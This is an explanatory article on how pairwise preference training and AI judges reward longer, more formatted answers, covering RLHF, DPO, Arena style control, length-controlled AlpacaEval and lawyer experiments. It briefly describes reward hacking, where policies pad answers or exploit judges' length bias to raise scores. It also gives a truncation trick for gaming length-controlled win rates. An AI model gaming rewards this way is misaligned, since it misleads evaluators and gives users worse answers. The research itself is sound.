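# Length and formatting in pairwise preference training, and whether longer answers are more helpful

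## How pairwise feedback trains a model, and the question about length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and other developers of chat models soon adopted it or similar methods. Judges tend to pick the longer answer and the one with more lists and headings, so the training moves models towards longer, more formatted answers. People still disagree about whether such answers help readers more, and up to what length.

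Developers first train a chat model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage, the model continues a passage instead of answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had completed only this first stage, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, wrote two sentences and stopped. Later training can therefore shorten a model's output too, so the drift towards longer answers needs a separate explanation.

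### One prompt, from label to policy

Suppose a model gives two answers, A and B, to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" A person reads both and labels A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair.

People are inconsistent when they give outputs a mark out of ten, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing them two outputs and asking only which is better. Human judgement is also expensive, so developers train a second model to predict it and then use that model to score outputs.

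Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, which OpenAI describes as ChatGPT's sibling. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for an initial round of fine-tuning and then rank four to nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. Ranking four outputs yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Such labels are noisy; the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

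The second model, the reward model, is usually a language model in which a single number replaces the usual predictions of words. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answers A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which adjusts the scores most strongly on the pairs the model got most wrong.

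Any feature of the text that helps predict the label can affect the score, since the formula has no terms for accuracy, clarity or length.

In the last step the chat model itself, now the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Without a check this can end in repetitive or freakish text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and a coefficient β sets the price of moving. Training then tries to maximise

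average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, restate a known result about this objective. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible policy is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

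A slight preference in the labels can become a strong tendency in the model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training recipes, used β = 0.05 for most of its runs. If answer A scores a tenth of a point higher than answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater would pick A 52.5% of the time. At the optimum with β = 0.05, the odds of the policy writing A rather than B go up by a factor of e², more than sevenfold. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum, and the scale of the scores differs from one reward model to the next. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, though the ranking of answers stays the same.

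### PPO, GRPO, best-of-n and DPO

Developers have several ways of getting from the pairs to better-scoring answers.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). An extra network estimates the expected score at each token. When the actual score is higher than the estimate, PPO makes the tokens that led to it more likely, and when the score is lower, it makes them less likely. PPO also stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has moved past a set limit, to keep any single batch from changing the model too much.

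Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek, drops that extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so training favors only answers that score above the group's mean.

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

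Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives the score as r = β log(π\*/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry score difference. DPO substitutes this expression for r and trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

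All of these methods take the labels as given, and the score is only a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score in ways that do not improve its answers. Over-optimization is closely related and occurs when training raises the score but produces answers that people judge to be worse.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grant in *A Long Way to Go* that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, since a longer answer may be more informative. But length may also be a shallow correlate of what people wanted, and the labels alone cannot show which it is. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons does not fix this. If the winning answers were mostly both fuller and longer, a score based on word count may fit the labels about as well as one based on content, but it would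 reward padding as much as content.

### Length, verbosity, structure and padding

People use these words almost interchangeably, and the egg is enough to separate them. Here are three possible answers.

| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | About ten minutes. | 3 |
| Fuller | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one, counting from when the egg goes into boiling water. Cool it under the cold tap afterwards, or it will go on cooking. | 33 |
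| Padded | Great question! Boiling an egg may seem simple, but getting the timing right makes all the difference. The ideal time depends on how you like your yolk. For a soft yolk, boil the egg for seven minutes. For a hard yolk, boil it for ten minutes. Count from when the egg goes into boiling water. Cool it under the cold tap afterwards, or it will go on cooking. With a little practice, you will get your eggs just the way you like them every time! | 85 |

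Length is the number of words or tokens in an answer. Padding is text that an editor could remove without loss to the reader. In the last answer, the padding is the three opening sentences and the closing one, which total 44 words. Verbosity is how many words an answer uses to convey its content. The padded answer is verbose even after the cuts, because its remaining 41 words convey only what 33 could. The three-word answer is not verbose, but it doesn't help someone who wants a soft yolk.

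Structure means visible formatting, such as lists, headings, bold text and tables. It can change while length stays the same. Putting the fuller answer into two bullet points under a bold heading adds a lot of structure but hardly any words.

What counts as padding depends on the reader. A practised cook could do without the sentence about the cold tap; a beginner could not.

In real models, greater length and more structure usually appear together. Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", both from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one before preference training and one after. The earlier answer is four plain paragraphs. The later one is longer and has numbered items, bulleted lists and bold labels, even though the developers used a version of DPO with a control for length. Lambert finds the information in the two similar. He calls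 this mix of length and formatting "chattiness", which is a fair description of how such models come across but doesn't distinguish whether raters liked the extra words or the bullets.

### What a label measures

A label records perceived helpfulness, meaning how good a rater or judge says an answer is. This is different from usefulness, which is what the answer lets its reader know, decide or do correctly. One source of the gap, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, is that their labelers had not written the prompts and could misread what users intended. Labelers also compared answers without having to use them. Labeler preference was also the main measure of the finished model, so a shared taste for length would have raised the measured success of the training along with the length of the answers. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies.

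Ouyang and colleagues had already noticed that InstructGPT could give long, hedging answers to simple questions. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT that November, it listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to over-optimization. The two causes need different remedies, since better labels alone would not stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors. OpenAI gave no figures for either cause. It was describing a model in the GPT-3.5 series, and has since added a note to the page that ChatGPT has changed substantially.

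AIwire (2022), a trade publication, relayed the statement on 6 December as a preference for "longer and more comprehensive answers", dropping the word "look". The omission matters because the dispute is about whether the preferred answers were more comprehensive or only seemed so. If trainers preferred answers that really were more comprehensive, the model learned something useful and overdid it, but if they preferred answers that looked thorough, it learned to look thorough.

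Plotted against length, perceived helpfulness could take one of three courses, and so could usefulness:

- It rises throughout, so that a longer answer is always at least a little better.
- It rises and then goes flat, because at some point the answer holds what the reader needed and further text neither helps nor hurts.
- It rises to a peak and then falls, because the reader has to dig for the useful part, or gives up before reaching it.

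As answers get longer, their ratings and usefulness may not rise together. If ratings keep rising after usefulness has peaked, training pushes the model toward answers that are too long, because it optimizes for ratings. If both keep rising, correcting for length makes answers less useful.

There is no reason to expect length and usefulness to be related in the same way for every question. A question about cooking an egg needs a two-sentence answer, while one about a tax return may need pages. In a pool of answers to many prompts, long answers may therefore look good because they belong to questions with a lot to explain. To measure the effect of length, an experimenter has to vary the length of answers to the same prompt and keep track of what the added words contain. Padding, by definition, cannot make an answer more useful, so tests that add padding may well get different results from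 tests that add content, and both results may be correct.

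## Why human raters choose longer, more structured answers

When two chatbots answer the same question, people pick the longer answer more often than not, and the margin grows with the difference in length. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports votes from the autumn of 2026, when visitors put questions to pairs of anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

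Other collections show a weaker tendency. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model, told to prefer the longer answer, reproduced 57.1% of the human choices on the public voting site Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people born in 75 countries. *RSI Arena* probably ran higher because several of its models gave very short answers. The tendency also varied by language in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. Annotators favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, where the longer one won 85.6% of comparisons for relevance. Raters weigh other things as well, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

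Raters may choose a longer answer because it contains more of what the person asked for. Raters who cannot check the facts may also take length and layout as signs of effort. Seeing two answers side by side may make it obvious what the shorter one leaves out, and a rater who has no use for the answer has little reason to mind its length. All four reasons could affect a single vote.

### More of what was asked

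Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation, that voters preferred complete and detailed answers. In their experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model. For a second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained came last in the first round, with a median answer length of 61 tokens. The new version's median was 508 tokens, and it trailed NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model by 35 rating points, down from 207. Those ratings adjust for length and formatting, so the gain suggests that voters liked something else about the longer answers.

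A model could also improve without writing longer answers. The model that StepFun's agent trained gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The median answer from GPT-6 Astra's model fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed near the top.

If people want completeness, extra length should matter most when answers are short. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found this pattern in 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Among shorter answers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Readers may have what they need after a few hundred words. But voters who judge by appearance could produce the same pattern, because an extra paragraph is more noticeable beside a short answer than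 beside a long one.

### Signs of thoroughness

In a standard psychological account of judgement, people infer qualities they cannot observe directly from visible cues, which may be unreliable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied this account to PRISM, whose participants had rated their chosen answers on attributes such as factuality and helpfulness. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The number of names and figures per hundred words, a rough measure of information density, had almost no relation to that perception. Lists and headings were associated with higher perceived helpfulness.

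Length may be a misleading cue here. But if two answers are equally dense, the one that is twice as long contains twice as many facts, and a participant who called it more informative would be right. The argument that length misleads is stronger where errors are hard to spot. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were longer but no safer.

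Content can sway raters only if they read it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in answers they went on to reject. Many annotators seem to have decided partway through.

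Raters who stopped reading early cannot have been influenced by the content they skipped, but they may have been influenced by how long the answer looked. They would also have spent no time on padding near the end. Hovering over every word is slower than ordinary reading and may have encouraged people to stop early, but de Langis and colleagues also left out the longest tenth of the items, where people might have skipped more.

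Voters can see bold text before they read an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes cast after one question with votes cast after a longer conversation, adjusting for length, other formatting and several features of the language. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after one question, but only 3.1% after several. The figure for vocabulary variety, which voters can notice only by reading, fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. This pattern looks like a first impression of bold text wearing off. That explanation fits length less well, because the figure for length fell from 10.9% to 7.7%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison may also reflect differences between voters, since people chose whether to continue a conversation or vote at once.

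### Two answers on one screen

A rater who sees only "About ten minutes" as the answer to how long to boil an egg may never wonder about soft yolks, but the omission is obvious when a fuller answer appears beside it. Raters have less reason to mark an answer down for an unnecessary sentence, because they can skip it.

Evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as expected from the models' overall scores. Choice theory predicts this when people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. A detail found in only one answer could decide the vote in the same way. The paper studied similarity between models, so applying its result to length is an inference.

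Raters also read answers under different conditions from ordinary users. De Langis and colleagues paid each participant $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, and nobody had to act on the winning answer. Someone who consults a chatbot thirty times a day loses time to each superfluous paragraph. Such a person would probably be less tolerant of length, but a proper test would give the same pairs to paid raters and to people who need the answers. Some developers now collect votes under conditions closer to daily use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes comparisons that appear during ordinary chats, with rankings that adjust for length, formatting and loading time.

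### Chatbot Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena (now Arena) ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers to their question. In 2024, Claude models ranked lower than many users expected from experience, and the small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high. *Does style matter?*, a post by LMSYS, the group then running the site, described a way to estimate how much of each model's score came from length and formatting.

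The ordinary ranking uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot one strength, β. Each vote is a row of data with +1 in the column for the chatbot on the left, −1 in the column for the one on the right, and 0 in all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left chatbot wins and 0 if it loses. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that best predict the outcomes.

Style control adds four columns, for length in tokens and for the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature f, the entry starts as

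(f_left − f_right) / (f_left + f_right)

Dividing by the sum turns an absolute difference into a proportional one. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The padded egg answer (85 words) against the fuller one (33 words) would give 0.44. For formatting, the ratio has an odd consequence: three lists against none and thirty lists against none both give 1. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale, so that each coefficient describes a difference of one standard deviation. The full model is

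P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where the z's are the four scaled differences and the γ's are their coefficients. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. A chatbot that wins mostly when its answers are longer loses some of its β, because the length term now accounts for those wins.

The coefficient for length was 0.249 in the regression with all four features, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If two chatbots are equally strong, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the longer-winded chatbot's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists raises the chance to just under 51%.

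LMSYS also fitted the model with the formatting features but without length. The coefficients were then 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headings and 0.056 for bold, roughly two to four times as large as before. When LMSYS instead kept length and removed the formatting features, the length coefficient rose only from 0.249 to 0.267. Most of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from length, because longer answers tend to contain lists.

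However, formatting had some effect beyond its association with length. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. With both controls, Claude 3 Opus ranked 10th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for very positive answers and −0.026 for neutral ones, while the one for emoji was close to zero (−0.004). In a simple count of wins, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that count also reflects which models tend to give cheerful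 answers and how long those answers are. The regression separates out these effects. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. Huang and colleagues applied the same method to the votes in *RSI Arena*, a separate site with its own models and visitors.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | *RSI Arena*, round one (95% interval) | *RSI Arena*, round two (95% interval) |
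|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

*RSI Arena* had only 795 usable votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, so its intervals are wide. Lists still mattered in both rounds, with coefficients well above Arena's. Bold text mattered in the first round, but its effect disappeared in the second. When longer answers also have more lists and bold text, the effects of these features are hard to separate with so few votes, and modest changes in the sample can change how much of the effect a regression attributes to each.

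The French data are large enough to show this with less noise. Zilinskas and colleagues measured style differently from Arena, so only the pattern is comparable. When lists were the only style feature in the model, each standard deviation increase in lists was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. This fell to 6.6% after adding the other formatting features, and to 1.7%, not distinguishable from zero, after adding length and language. The figure for bold also fell, from 27.0% to 19.0% and then 11.0%, but bold kept an association of its own, slightly larger than the 8.3% for length. Lists therefore seem to be a stand-in for other features in both the French and the original Arena votes, while bold seems to be one only in Arena's.

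These regressions cannot establish why people voted as they did. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that length might correlate with real quality. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be right. If style control attributes such wins to length, it removes the effect of quality from the ranking along with the effect of bias. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to determine the cause.

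Rankings can change a great deal depending on whether style is treated as a bias. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and first with it, while Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. If the adjustment mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked seven such benchmarks and found that controlling for formatting instead lowered the agreement on all seven. The differences were too small to be conclusive, and the broadest benchmark didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

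### Lawyers judge the same pairs again

An experiment that changes answer length can get closer to the cause. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgmentBench* with legal work, such as summarising an agreement or drafting questions for a client. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs for 30 tasks at three levels of quality, asking for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and judgement. Fifty-one lawyers then compared outputs in pairs.

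The better output, by this definition, was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The lawyers picked the better output 66.9% of the time. They evidently didn't always choose the longer document, since that would have scored about 99%, but a loose preference for length could still explain most of their success.

Two details make this plausible. First, the better output won 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in length and 65.7% of those with the largest, as one would expect if the lawyers noticed which document was longer but paid little attention to how much longer. Second, the median comparison took only 1.92 minutes, although the outputs differed by more than 595 words in half the pairs. The lawyers saw each output in two pairs, so they didn't have to read everything afresh each time, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring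 the longer output.

To find out, they reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent output and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length that exceeded the excellent output by as many words as the original had fallen short. If the excellent output had 1,800 words and the weaker one 1,200, the target was 2,400. They accepted a new version if it was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent output. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 such pairs, each matched to a pair they had judged before.

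| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent output won before | Excellent output won after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% interval: 11.3 to 41.1). After the change, the lawyers preferred the output written to the lower standard more than half the time.

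Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original preference was associated with length. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the part associated with length and Q is the rest, then

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Half the drop gives L = 13.3 points, leaving Q = 7.0. Length was therefore associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, and at equal length the excellent output would have won about 57% of the time. The interval for Q's share is wide, from 5.8% to 56.5%, and does not account for the possibility that judgements on the same task may be related.

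Yang and colleagues stress that the 66% does not measure length bias. A model that has to write twice as much may add useful analysis, in which case the new version deserved some of its extra votes. Choosing versions by word count may also have changed their quality in other ways. "Intermediate" describes the instructions the model received, and a long text written under those instructions could be better than a short one. Changing the length, along with whatever else changed with it, reversed the lawyers' preference, but the experiment did not hold the content fixed, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

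In *JudgmentBench*, the same lawyers also scored outputs for other tasks one at a time against a detailed checklist. The better output received the higher score in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. The better output was almost always the longer one, so longer outputs had much less of an advantage under the checklist than in direct comparison. Seeing two outputs together may make the fuller one look stronger, which could explain part of the difference. But the checklists also limited what could earn points and deducted points for irrelevant material, so the side-by-side view isn't necessarily the cause.

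### What people reward and what they ask for

Before using any chatbot, participants in PRISM rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety, but they were not asked about length. They then held several conversations. In each one, up to four chatbots answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

In their reanalysis, Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt, rated by the same participant, so differences between prompts or between raters cannot account for the results. They also adjusted for the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen. Length had the largest weight of the twelve features they measured:

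| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

These are associations in observational data, and the other features are crude measures. Relevance, for example, is the similarity between the prompt and the answer, computed with a language model, so the length coefficient may include some of the effect of real relevance.

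The participants' written comments suggest that many of them did want more. In these comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked at least once for a shorter one. Detail was praised by 32% and brevity by 12%. Chen and colleagues found these comments with keyword rules that missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. An independent coder who checked a sample found that about three-quarters of the requests the rules had picked out were genuine.

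However, the answers were short, with a median length of 57 words, and came from late-2023 models under a length cap. People who wanted more than 57 words could still want less than a modern chatbot typically writes. The median answer on Compar:IA was 691 tokens.

People also differed in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven would have preferred shorter answers on balance. The weight was greater for longer prompts and for conversations about controversial topics, so the same person's preference could change from one conversation to another.

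Participants who had asked, unprompted, for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Participants' stated relative priorities among the surveyed attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. Their explanations of particular choices closely followed how factual or helpful they had found the answer, but were only weakly related to its length.

A developer could in principle use such differences to give each person answers of a suitable length. But with a median of six conversations per participant, Chen and colleagues could barely estimate the individual weights. Adding what people had written in other conversations improved predictions of their choices by only 0.13 percentage points. A reward model that scores an answer the same way for every user will in practice follow the majority, and most PRISM participants were rating very short answers.

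## How AI judges treat length and formatting

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a human rater. Developers use AI judges mainly to save money. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a GPT-4 verdict costs about five cents, compared with 75 cents for three minutes of a person's time.

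*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A program fills a template with the question, the two answers and an instruction to act as an impartial judge. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie, which the program stores as the label. In other versions, the judge scores a single answer or receives a correct solution to compare against. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and an early Claude model only 24% of the time. A common precaution is to ask twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

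An AI judge's bias toward longer answers, like a human rater's, can distort both the labels that train a model and the evaluation of the trained model. It may distort the training labels more. *AudioJudge* (2025) used pairs that had been rated as ties to test models that judge spoken answers, and every judge favoured the longer answer. The ranking of the chatbots barely changed, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias favoured no particular chatbot. In training, both answers often come from the same model and are similar in quality, so length bias could decide many more of the labels.

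### Two tests from 2023

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures were not random guessing.

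Saito and colleagues had a small chatbot, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers. When the lengths differed a lot, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in a public dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of bias is based on this gap in agreement, with zero meaning no gap. The bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

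This defines bias relative to people, who also tended to prefer longer answers in that dataset. That is the relevant comparison for a developer who wants a cheap substitute for human raters. But noise in the human labels could produce part of the gap. If longer answers are usually better, a human vote for the shorter answer is more likely to be a mistake than a vote for the longer one, and an accurate judge would disagree with that mistake.

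### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than a baseline answer, which also comes from GPT-4 Turbo. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that a single sentence in the prompt could change how often GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 64.3% when it was told to answer "with as much detail as possible" and 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as it could while still giving the necessary information.

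They therefore fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, much as Arena's style control does with human votes. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts

P(m wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how much length matters for this model. The last part accounts for the instruction, where γ_x is how hard it is for the baseline and the ψ's are how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty.

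The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have sharply diminishing returns. Because tanh never reverses direction, the regression cannot detect a length beyond which answers get worse.

The coefficient γ_x is estimated once, from all the models together, and the other coefficients are estimated separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

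To estimate what would happen if both answers were equally long, they set Δ to zero, which removes the length term:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Suppose a model's strength relative to the baseline is −0.4, its φ is 1, and the instruction term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. A second standard deviation of length raises the chance to 63.7%, and a third only to 64.5%. Without the length term, the chance is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the regression predicts that the model would lose at equal length. The published figure is the average of the predictions without the length term over all 805 instructions.

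The adjustment made the score much harder to raise by asking for more words:

| Model | Concise, ordinary and detailed prompts: raw win rate | The same prompts: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

Across the models tested, the spread in scores between the three prompts fell from 25% to 10% of the average score. Claude 2.1 still scored higher when asked for detail. The regression may not have removed all of the judge's preference for length, or the detailed answers may really have been better.

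After the adjustment for length, the models that fell furthest on the leaderboard were open ones trained with RLHF, while a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. The adjustment also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is a little surprising, because Arena's votes also favour longer answers and its ranking did not adjust for length at the time. One explanation is that developers had tuned some models to score well with the AI judge in ways that worked less well on people. However, the comparison covered only 38 models, and the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

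The method can also be gamed by shortening answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost all the losses then came from very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ, so that the regression explains poor results by the model's strength first, lowered it to 12.2%.

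### What the extra words contain

To explain why judges favour longer answers, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers correctness, consistency, tone and whatever else makes an answer acceptable regardless of its length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, given the instruction. Hu and colleagues measure it as a conditional entropy, using von Neumann's formula −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, where the λ's are the eigenvalues of a matrix representing the text and add up to one. If the text repeats itself, a few eigenvalues dominate and the entropy is low. If the text is varied, the eigenvalues are more even and the entropy is higher. The formula does not measure whether the information is true or wanted.

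The first experiment used AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both writer and judge, and lowered desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or filled with broad, unrelated detail won far less than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers. GPT-4's own answer, pasted three times in a row, also did worse than a single copy, so length alone clearly didn't determine the judge's preferences.

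Hu and colleagues then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. But entropy rises with word count in their data, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for information from a preference for a lot of varied text.

AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' alternative to the length-controlled win rate, compares answers of similar length from the start. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to every instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and each tested answer is compared with the reference from its own band. Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work in technology or research compare the answers. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts. The third prompt asked for a detailed,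 relevant and logical response.

| Prompt | People, AlpacaEval | AI judge, AlpacaEval | AI judge, length-controlled | People, AdapAlpaca | AI judge, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
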